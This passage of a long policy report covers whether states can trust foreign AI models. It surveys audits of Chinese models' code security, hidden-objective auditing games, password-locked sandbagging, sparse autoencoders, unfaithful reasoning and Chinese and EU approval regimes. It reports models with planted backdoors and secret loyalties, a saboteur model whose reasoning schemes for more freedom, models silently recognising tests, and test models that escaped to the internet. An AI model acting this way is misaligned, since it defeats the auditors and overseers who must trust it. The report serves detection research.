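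Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests that use public questions. CrowdStrike published its list of phrases, so DeepSeek or a sceptical government could run a similar experiment and publish its own results. Outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's hijacking test because its questions are private. Secrecy stops suppliers from preparing for a test, but it also means other governments have to take the American results on trust.

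A state that distrusts both China and the United States might compare answers from their models, but the models may not be independent. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others of training their models on vast numbers of answers from American ones. If they are right, a Chinese model may agree with Claude or GPT partly because it learned from their answers, including their mistakes.

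### Side effect or sabotage

Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen claims to have found sabotage. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Booz Allen writes that "we do not have proof that code flaws are intentionally introduced", and that it saw no backdoors. In Booz Allen's webinar *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* (2026), its researchers compared the models to a builder who uses weaker mortar in a castle wall rather than adding a secret gate. When asked for the root cause, they said it was hard to say.

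CrowdStrike suggests that the flaws are a side effect of censorship training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its models to comply. Other researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect they call emergent misalignment. R1 may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association may have affected the code it writes. Lawfare considers the concern justified for Chinese models, and notes CrowdStrike's warning that models from elsewhere may also have trigger words.

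Earlier figures from the same research fit this explanation. Tom's Hardware reports that R1's code was flawed 42.1% of the time when the request was made on behalf of the Islamic State. American developers would also train a model to avoid helping the Islamic State, so the flawed code looks more like a general reaction to disreputable customers than a way of serving Beijing.

Kimi is harder to explain this way. It cited Chinese law when refusing sensitive requests, which suggests that it had been through similar training, but its code for the US government was no worse than usual. Censorship training evidently does not have to damage a model's programming. Booz Allen's researchers suggest that the models may instead have been distracted. When a prompt mentioned a federal agency, some models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning debating Chinese policy before they started programming. This explanation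 is plausible for the models that show their reasoning, but Qwen3-Coder, which had by far the largest effect, shows little of it.

Heim told Fox News that he found deliberate triggers "pretty implausible" in this case, and that the difference in security was probably not large in practice. The kind of flaws found supports his view, since they were common ones that any competent hacker could exploit, like those in Huawei's equipment. "US federal agency" would also be a poor choice of secret trigger, since it is one of the first phrases an American tester would try. But according to the same article, researchers have trained models to write insecure code on a signal, so the technique exists. Crypto AG's owners also wanted their weaknesses to look like mistakes, so flaws that look accidental could still be deliberate.

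If Qwen writes worse code for a ministry's staff, the ministry can use another model or pay for more thorough checks without knowing whether the cause is sabotage or clumsy training. It would need to know the cause before accusing Alibaba or deciding whether to believe the company's promise of a fix. The number of flaws cannot establish intent, however many tests are run. Training data that paired American customers with deliberately bad code would be strong evidence of intent, as would an instruction to engineers to prepare such data, but the supplier would hold both.

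Booz Allen's researchers said they had begun looking for signs of deliberate steering in the models' internal activity. Researchers could also test the side-effect explanation without China's help. They could take a model whose training they know, train one copy only on censored political answers, leave another unchanged, and give both CrowdStrike's programming tasks. If only the censored copy wrote worse code for tasks involving Tibet, a side effect would be enough to explain R1's behaviour, though DeepSeek might still have caused it deliberately.

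## Experiments in finding a model's hidden objective

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen could not tell whether anyone had intended the flaws they found. Researchers who plant an aim in a model know the right answer, so they can score other people's attempts to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, run at Anthropic. The researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 an objective and trained it to keep that objective secret. They then asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it.

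### Four teams and one model

The model had dozens of odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) mentions that it put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. In training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. This model's habits all arose because it had read about what reward models score highly and had learned to produce it, whether or not users would like it. To win, a team had to name that cause rather than just list the habits.

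The teams had up to three days. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders (an interpretability tool), prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model as an ordinary customer would, did not find the objective.

The fourth team's failure is weaker evidence for white-box access than it seems, because the team lacked both the weights and the data, and it is unclear which of the two it needed. One failed team is also a small sample. A receiving state would usually have the weights without the data, and none of the four teams was in that position.

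Later experiments used AI agents as auditors, which can play the same auditing game many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent, with interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data, found the model's hidden objective 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate their ability.

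In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, auditors no longer had access to the training data. They found the hidden objective less than 3% of the time, even with the older interpretability tools, because those tools had worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd habits to the documents that caused them. A new tool raised the rate to between 12% and 15%. Auditors in the receiving state's position therefore still missed the objective in at least 85% of attempts, even with the best tool tested.

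### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a model processes each word, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model represents each concept with many numbers and reuses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program designed to rewrite the list as a combination of a few recognisable concepts, called features.

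Call the list of activations *x*. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature is present:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The autoencoder learns the weights *w*ᵢ and the number *b*ᵢ in its own training. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results, and the maximum turns any negative result into zero. Each feature also has a direction *d*ᵢ, which is a list as long as *x*. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions in proportion to the strengths, plus a constant list *c*:

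*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Training on a large amount of text then makes this total as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The left term is the error in the rebuilt list. The right term is a penalty for using features, with a weight λ that the researchers set. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, which would explain nothing.

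Suppose the activations are two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and there are three features of equal length: "recipes" with direction (1, 0), "scores" with direction (0, 1), and "pleasing a scorer" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Recipes at strength 1.2 and scores at strength 1.6 would together rebuild the activations exactly. So would "pleasing a scorer" alone at strength 2, since 2 × 0.6 is 1.2 and 2 × 0.8 is 1.6. The penalty is 2.8λ for the first solution and 2λ for the second, so the single feature gives a lower training loss. If that feature's weights are also (0.6, 0.8) and its *b* is zero, the first formula gives its strength as 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2, which matches the value above.

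Researchers, or another AI model, name the autoencoder's features by looking at the passages in which each one is strongest and describing what they have in common. An auditor might notice that a feature found mainly in text about reward models is also active during an ordinary request for a cake recipe. This is only a clue, because a feature shows that the model represents something, which may have had no effect on the answer. The auditor can test for an effect by turning the feature down and asking for the recipe again.

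Anthropic's newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses sentences instead of features. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of activations in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match, so a useful description has to carry much of the information in the original list. Descriptions can still be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. An auditor can find that kind of error by rereading the text, but a made-up motive is much harder to detect, and Anthropic looks for independent evidence before fully trusting such a finding.

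### Linear probes and the British auditing games

Auditors using a linear probe choose a concept in advance, whereas with a sparse autoencoder they search through features without knowing which will matter. To build the probe, they collect the model's activations on examples with and without the concept, then fit weights *w* and a bias *b* so that the score *w* · *x* + *b* is high when the activations *x* come from the first group and low when they come from the second. The small program in Casper and colleagues' example, which guesses a user's politics from the model's internal activity, could be a linear probe. Probes take little compute, but they can't detect a concept nobody thought to look for, and they also give high scores to anything that resembles the chosen concept.

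In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), Britain's AISI and its partners tested probes and other methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model conceals its ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, though two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

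The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the models without retraining them, and classified only one of the five correctly. It correctly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three harmless models. It wrongly cleared Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team probably overstated its confidence because the rules rewarded firm verdicts, but its verdicts were still less accurate than guessing.

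The blue team trained probes on activations from a model told to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores for dishonesty across many tests, but they also gave high scores to double negatives, and they did not work at all on Oak. The team had no principled way to tell which readings were right, so it relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and these methods misled it.

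One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of the model the team had received as a trusted reference, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team estimated a 95% chance that Yew was sandbagging because they expected a larger model to do better. A receiving state would be just as likely to mistake ordinary poor performance in a rival's model for deliberate deception.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could retrain the models. It trained a suspect model on a single correct answer from a stronger model, then retested it. Cedar's results jumped, and the team correctly flagged it. But one harmless model also improved by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so the team still suspected it. The team ran out of time to retrain Yew, so it never cleared that model. It also didn't retrain Oak on the task where Oak was sandbagging, which would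 probably have exposed it, and it withdrew its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak. In the end, the team had classified two of the five models correctly.

Retraining on a correct answer suits tests of ability, but it would help much less with the treaty adviser, because officials who already had the correct advice would not need the adviser.

### AI auditors and AuditBench

A game with five models cannot give reliable rates. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, is close to the treaty case. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

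The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best additional tool. With this black-box tool, a second AI model wrote many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

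Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help in one case. A model expressed scepticism of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. Through conversation alone, the AI investigator found this in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the features correctly indicated programming contests as the subject, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Human experts, or the stronger AI models released since, might have used the clue better.

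Two more studies found that internal access added little. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes an AI auditor that completed a routine audit of small clinical prediction networks using only queries and a calculator. In CHIVE, a project of Anthropic's fellows programme, AI agents tried to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

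Holding the weights is still useful, even though the best tools in AuditBench use only inputs and outputs. Those tools require control over the exact text that enters the model, including text written as if the model had produced it. Chat services rarely allow that, but a state with its own copy can do it as often as it likes.

### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the investigator never had to decide whether one existed. A state receiving a copy of an AI system would have to decide this, and the blue team's suspicion of all three harmless models suggests that it is hard to do.

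Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, checked how often a model with no planted quirk appears to confess to one. They pressed the model to name its goal, and an AI judge compared its answers with each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. For 12 behaviours, at most 1.5% of the answers matched. For the other two, seeking an emotional bond with users and promoting itself, up to 16.5% matched, because a model pressed to name a goal often invents one, such as keeping users engaged. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models also often admitted to faults they did not have when their activations were adjusted to make them more honest.

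An alarm is weak evidence if false alarms are common. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 systems are compromised, and that an auditor catches every one but also flags half of the sound ones. The auditor would flag 100 compromised systems and 450 sound ones, so an alarm would raise the probability that a system is compromised from 10% to only about 18%.

Auditors have done well against models that don't try to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models. He identified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating transcripts were a small share of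 the total. The researcher found those transcripts by reading the ones with the worst scores.

| Experiment | Auditors | Planted behaviour found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | Not tested |
| Taylor and colleagues, without retraining | Human team | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with retraining | Human team | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |
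| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | In 22% to 51% of runs, averaged over tools, depending on how the models were trained | Not tested |

### What written reasoning leaves out

Auditors would need few of these tools if they could rely on a model's written reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how far they can in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Otherwise, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

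Those models are old now, but newer ones also leave things out. In 2026 Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in words, to look for signs that Claude had recognised a test. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the signs appeared 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations with users. This is weaker evidence than the hint experiment, because the descriptions may be mistaken and a model can recognise a test without acting differently.

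Written reasoning can still reveal a model's hidden objective. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs received an order to release an AI model without authorisation. It looked up the rule cited in the order, found that it did not exist, and refused. The reply alone would have seemed admirable, but in its reasoning the saboteur had written that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and that refusing might earn it more freedom if this was a test. Incriminating reasoning is therefore good reason for alarm, though its absence offers little reassurance.

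A ministry can run the hint experiment on its own copy of the treaty adviser without looking inside the model. Officials could submit 200 draft treaties, each once as written and once with the two countries' names and forces swapped. If the swap changes the advice from "accept" to "reject" in 60 cases where the terms are otherwise equal, the countries' identities affected the advice in those cases. If only five of the 60 explanations mention this influence, the officials know not to rely on the explanations.

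### What a state could do without the supplier

The state's experts can use most white-box methods without the supplier's help. They can train probes on examples they write themselves, and sparse autoencoders on ordinary text, which is how Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoders for its 2026 version of the game. Natural language autoencoders take more computing power because they require further training of two copies of the model, but Anthropic has published the code for them and trained versions for several open models.

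Other methods need something to compare the model with. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that interpretability tools generally worked best when researchers could compare a model's activations with those of the version it came from. Some suppliers publish that earlier version, known as the base model, alongside the finished one. A state could then look for what changed between them, but it would miss a hidden aim that the supplier had put into both.

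Prasanna and colleagues' main experiment also depends on the base model. They trained a second model, the student, on the suspect model's answers to everyday questions, and then asked the student about its hidden quirk. With the most direct prompt, students revealed the quirk in up to 65% of their answers on average, compared with 22% for the suspect models. The gain largely disappeared when the student and the suspect had different base models.

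| Method | What the state needs besides the weights | Can it proceed alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Its own examples of the concept | Yes |
| Sparse or natural language autoencoder | Ordinary text and computing power | Yes |
| Retraining on correct answers | A few answers it knows to be right | Yes, for tests of ability |
| Comparison with an earlier version; questioning a student model | The supplier's base model | Only if the supplier has published it |
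| Tracing behaviour to its source | The training data | No |

The last row matters most for establishing intent. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. A foreign government with the same weights and tool might have noticed the same clues, but it would have had no training data to search for the cause. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that queries rarely exposed a loyalty confined to narrow circumstances, but an AI monitor reading the training data could pick out suspicious examples. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats auditing the data and auditing the model as separate defences, and describes both as significantly underdeveloped.

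### From test models to a capable adversary

The models in these experiments differ from a rival's product in ways that mostly make them easier to audit. Researchers usually add one behaviour to a finished model with brief further training, which can leave traces that interpretability tools pick up easily. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted their training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily the tools could read the quirk still varied widely with the training method. It was often hardest to read when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training, as a supplier could. A tool that succeeds on one test model may therefore fail on another that behaves the same way.

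Taylor and colleagues also restricted the red team by not allowing it to train its models against white-box detectors. A supplier has no such restriction and can try every published tool on its model before release, much as Crypto AG's owners checked their ciphers against the usual statistical tests. A supplier could hide planted behaviour even better from a state that can only query the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviour cannot be found with any feasible number of queries.

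Some differences favour the state. The blue team had 240 person-hours in all, while a government could assign dozens of people for a year. It could also use much better AI investigators than Claude Haiku 4.5. An AuditBench run succeeded only if the investigator named the behaviour, but a ministry might reject an adviser just because something about it looked wrong.

These detection rates can still be put into the earlier calculation about suspicion. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 22% of runs. If a state's auditors did as well against a hostile supplier and never raised a false alarm, 78 of 100 compromised systems would pass the audit, as would all 900 sound ones. A clean audit would then lower the suspicion from 10% to 8%. The investigator succeeded in 87% of runs when it used the best tool on the document-trained models with the weaker training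 against confession. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the suspicion to 1.4%. Nobody knows how hard a real adversary's model would be to audit, and it could be harder than any in the benchmark.

A state can at least test its own auditors on the model it plans to use. One team could make several copies of the treaty adviser, plant a different bias in each of some copies, and leave the rest unchanged. A second team would then try to identify the altered copies. The results would give the state a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for its own staff and tools on that model. However, the unchanged copies are free of hidden objectives only if the supplier's original is. If the auditors keep flagging an unchanged copy, they may be wrong, as the blue team was about Yew, or they may have found a hidden objective in the original.

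## How China and the European Union decide which models to admit

Auditors may need months to judge whether a model has a hidden objective, and they may still be wrong. Meanwhile, governments have to decide which models people may use. China tests a model's answers before a company can offer the model to the public. In the European Union, two public bodies have begun testing Chinese open-weight models, and at least one runs them on its own secure computers. The European Commission does not plan to use these models in its daily work.

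### How a service gets approval in China

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before releasing a generative AI service to the public in China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This includes all typical chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk. A company files its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and gets a filing number that it must show to users.

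Companies had filed 346 services by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, including 133 from September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model can instead register it at the regulator's local office, which is a lighter procedure, and another 955 apps had been registered this way.

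In China, the company first tests its own model and submits a report. The authorities then test the model directly, in several rounds. ChinaTalk contrasts this with an older algorithm register that was largely a formality. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the system as pre-market approval and notes that the public sees little more than the developer's name and the service's stated purpose. A foreign government can therefore learn that DeepSeek passed, but not its score.

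### Thirty-one risks and three sets of questions

The national standard behind these tests, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). A police research institute helped draft the standard, as did several companies whose models have to meet it, including Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

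The Chinese standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting violence or pornography. The next three groups cover nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The last group covers gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive uses such as medical information and critical infrastructure.

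The company writes three sets of questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Test | Minimum number of questions | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers are clean |
| Does it refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

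The third test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to answer any political questions. The test questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, with at least 20 on each. A model therefore has to discuss Chinese politics acceptably, which gives developers a reason to teach it approved answers.

This may be why some Chinese models state official positions without being asked. The Washington think tank CEPA describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, asked about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". That sentence would not count against the model in Beijing, but it could lower the model's score on an American test for official Chinese narratives.

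The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, so a developer can't meet it just by blocking forbidden words on its website. It has to change the model itself, through its choice of training data or further training. If it then releases those weights, anyone who downloads them gets the effects too. This probably explains the Qwen answers on China that officials in Paris complained about. They were using a copy on the ministry's own system, so Alibaba's website filters could not have been responsible. The explanation is uncertain because Alibaba may have released different weights from those it filed.

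The effects also seem hard to undo. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* cites research by the China Media Project, which found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance in them.

### What a model can pass without showing

The test has no separate pass mark for each risk. Suppose a company writes 2,000 questions, including 50 on separatism, the minimum for a risk in that group. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those 50. A model that failed all 25 but answered everything else acceptably would score 97.5% and pass easily. The test can reduce the overall amount of forbidden content, but it is poorly suited to finding a rare failure on one subject.

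If Beijing tested an American treaty adviser this way, the adviser could pass all three tests and still leave the spare missiles out of its brief, because a list of true statements about launchers contains none of the 31 risks. The standard does require measures to make answers more accurate, but it sets no minimum accuracy score, and assessors only check that the company's technical plans include such measures.

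The standard treats backdoors in much the same way. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find. A company meets this requirement if its plans include a way of looking for backdoors and its records show that it looked. This is useful when an outsider may have planted a backdoor, for example by slipping poisoned examples into the training data, but it offers no protection from a company that planted one itself.

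The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. They also doubt that China can enforce its stricter requirements while its AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

Assessors in China nevertheless have access that a receiving state would want. They can read a developer's training records, and they check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data by hand. At least 96% of those items must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content. This access is close to the fourth level in Casper and colleagues' scheme. The assessors use it to look for forbidden content, missing licences and personal information, but they could also use it to look for examples that teach a model to favour someone.

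Another gap concerns AI agents, which answer questions and also act on a user's behalf. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China's rules cover a model's output more completely than any other country's rules do, but don't yet cover agents. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) reports that China's standards body is preparing a mandatory standard for agents.

### Foreign models in China

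Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University points out in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that China has not approved any American model. American AI companies do not officially serve users in China, so the lack of approval doesn't mean that any of their models failed the tests. Chinese researchers and companies still use the models through proxy servers abroad, which the authorities long tolerated. In 2026 the authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, claiming that security flaws let the United States monitor what users do.

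Foreign companies can still offer AI products in China, though not with their own models, by building on a Chinese model that has already completed its filing. AppInChina, a firm that sells help with the process, recommends this for apps aimed at Chinese users in its *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. To get its own model approved, a foreign company would have to let assessors examine its training data and records, which American developers would probably refuse even if both governments allowed it.

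### Nvidia's H20 chips

The same regulator has also asked a foreign supplier to show that its product contains nothing hidden. On 31 July 2025 it summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and provide supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20, an AI chip, for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and that American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely as mature.

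Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against hidden off switches because hackers could find and use them.

Reber gave a good reason for a chipmaker not to build an off switch, but his argument could not show that Nvidia had left one out. Crypto AG also had good commercial reasons to sell secure machines, yet it sold rigged ones. Even with Nvidia's complete designs, Chinese engineers would have had to find any flaws in them and confirm that the finished chips matched, much as the inspectors in Banbury had to match Huawei's source code to its binaries.

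The regulator had cited statements by Americans, not a backdoor that Chinese engineers had found. According to the National Law Review, Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and let sales resume in July, so the summons came just as the chip was about to compete with Chinese ones again. The demand, which no supplier can satisfy, is consistent with China sincerely suspecting Nvidia, wanting to protect its own chipmakers, or both.

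### The American order of June 2026

If a product runs on the supplier's own computers, a government can cut off access without a hidden switch. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide, as The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* explains.

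A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos remained restricted. According to the National Law Review, none of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the American government publishes its rules. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next".

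European officials had particular reason to worry about Mythos because it is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic first gave an earlier version to selected organisations in April, none of them based in the EU (Semafor, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). After the June order, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (China Daily, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). She later argued that Europe could not rely only on foreign suppliers for capabilities critical to its security, according to cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade*.

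### Dependence as a reason to accept a less trusted copy

The order strengthened the case for open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Soon afterwards, the German professor Jürgen Seitz argued in an article discussed by Lingua Sinica that Europe should run them on European servers while it develops its own. The German search engine Ecosia replaced OpenAI's models with those of France's Mistral in May 2026, then dropped Mistral a few months later for open models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială* reports that the switch roughly halved Ecosia's costs. Ecosia's chief executive said that Mistral's models were a year behind the competition.

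The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that adopting Chinese models uncritically just replaces one dependency with another. Küsters, in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, accepts that Chinese models look like insurance against being cut off by Washington, but thinks choosing China as a partner could be dangerous in the medium term.

The letter from Washington took effect at once, but if an agency runs its own copy of a Chinese model, Beijing can withhold only future models from it. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that China's commerce ministry has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, and that the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones.

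Dependence makes a spare copy more valuable but no more trustworthy. Suppose a team that defends government networks loses its American model, worth 10 points a week, for three weeks. A Chinese copy might be worth 8 points a week, because staff would have to check its work more carefully. Using it would recover 24 of the 30 lost points. If the copy has a 5% chance of doing serious harm in those three weeks, using it makes sense only if that harm would be less than 480 points, since 5% of 480 is 24.

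Whether the harm would stay below that limit depends on the task. A false report of a software flaw wastes an engineer's afternoon. Bad advice on an arms treaty could do far more than 480 points of harm, so the officials would do better to wait out a three-week outage than to ask a rival's model about a treaty.

### What the European bodies are testing

In October 2026, EU officials confirmed for the first time that the Joint Research Centre (the European Commission's science service) and ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) were testing Chinese open-weight models. Stanciuc (2026) reports what the officials told Politico in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

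The Joint Research Centre is comparing Chinese models with leading American and European ones to assess their abilities, shortcomings and risks. It runs them on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences, so the developers take no part in the tests and don't see the questions. The Commission doesn't plan to use the models in its daily work. One official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the study, so it mainly measures ability, as most of CAISI's tests do.

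Less is public about ENISA's trial. The agency's director, Juhan Lepassaar, said it was testing a couple of Chinese models. ENISA and the research centre are also building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where energy companies, banks and hospitals can try AI tools on imitation networks. The European Commission announced the platform in July as part of a plan that also promises guidance on how European organisations can get access to the most advanced models.

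ENISA is also careful with American models. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of asking for access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the timing was awkward because Anthropic had just disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Whichever country a model comes from, a test environment protects other systems only if someone sets it up correctly.

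The agency's work with OpenAI's models suggests what it might safely do with a Chinese one. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* describes how a model found four flaws in the code of an EU project. The most serious let an attacker reset a password with an old account-recovery link, because the program did not check whether the link had already been used. Anyone can confirm this by trying a link twice. Poland's computer emergency team also used OpenAI's models to find six flaws in MikroTik router software, and tested each suspected flaw on real systems before publishing.

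A Chinese model could do this work without anyone having to trust its reports, but it could still leave out a flaw that Chinese intelligence was exploiting. ENISA is well placed to check for such omissions because it has models from both countries and could give them the same code, then have engineers examine any flaw that only one model reported. A single miss would mean little, but a Chinese model that repeatedly missed serious flaws in one company's products while finding similar flaws elsewhere would deserve suspicion.

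### Approving answers and confining models

China uses its filing system to decide which models hundreds of millions of people may use, mostly models from companies it can punish. The European bodies are using their trials to study models from companies they have little power over. They have not set a general rule for admitting Chinese weights, and Ecosia did not need their permission.

Approving a model by its answers lets people use the service, but the supplier knows roughly what the authorities will ask and can train the model for it. Confining a model requires no cooperation from the supplier and limits the damage the model can do to other systems, even if every test has missed something. But confinement doesn't protect against bad advice once officials act on it.

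Neither arrangement would currently cover the treaty adviser. China's standard applies to services for the public, so it does not cover a model that only a ministry's staff can use. The Joint Research Centre's study is not meant to approve anything for use.

Other governments judge models by their origin. According to the National Law Review, South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national AI programme for relying on components that others had trained. Singapore, by contrast, rebuilt its main national model on Qwen. A rule based on origin is easy to apply if suppliers are honest about where their models come from, but a model's origin doesn't show how it behaves.

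European testers could still usefully borrow the Chinese standard's requirement that the questions cover every language a service supports. CEPA describes an audit in which a group called Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's talking points or added misleading details.

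### Censorship and trade protection

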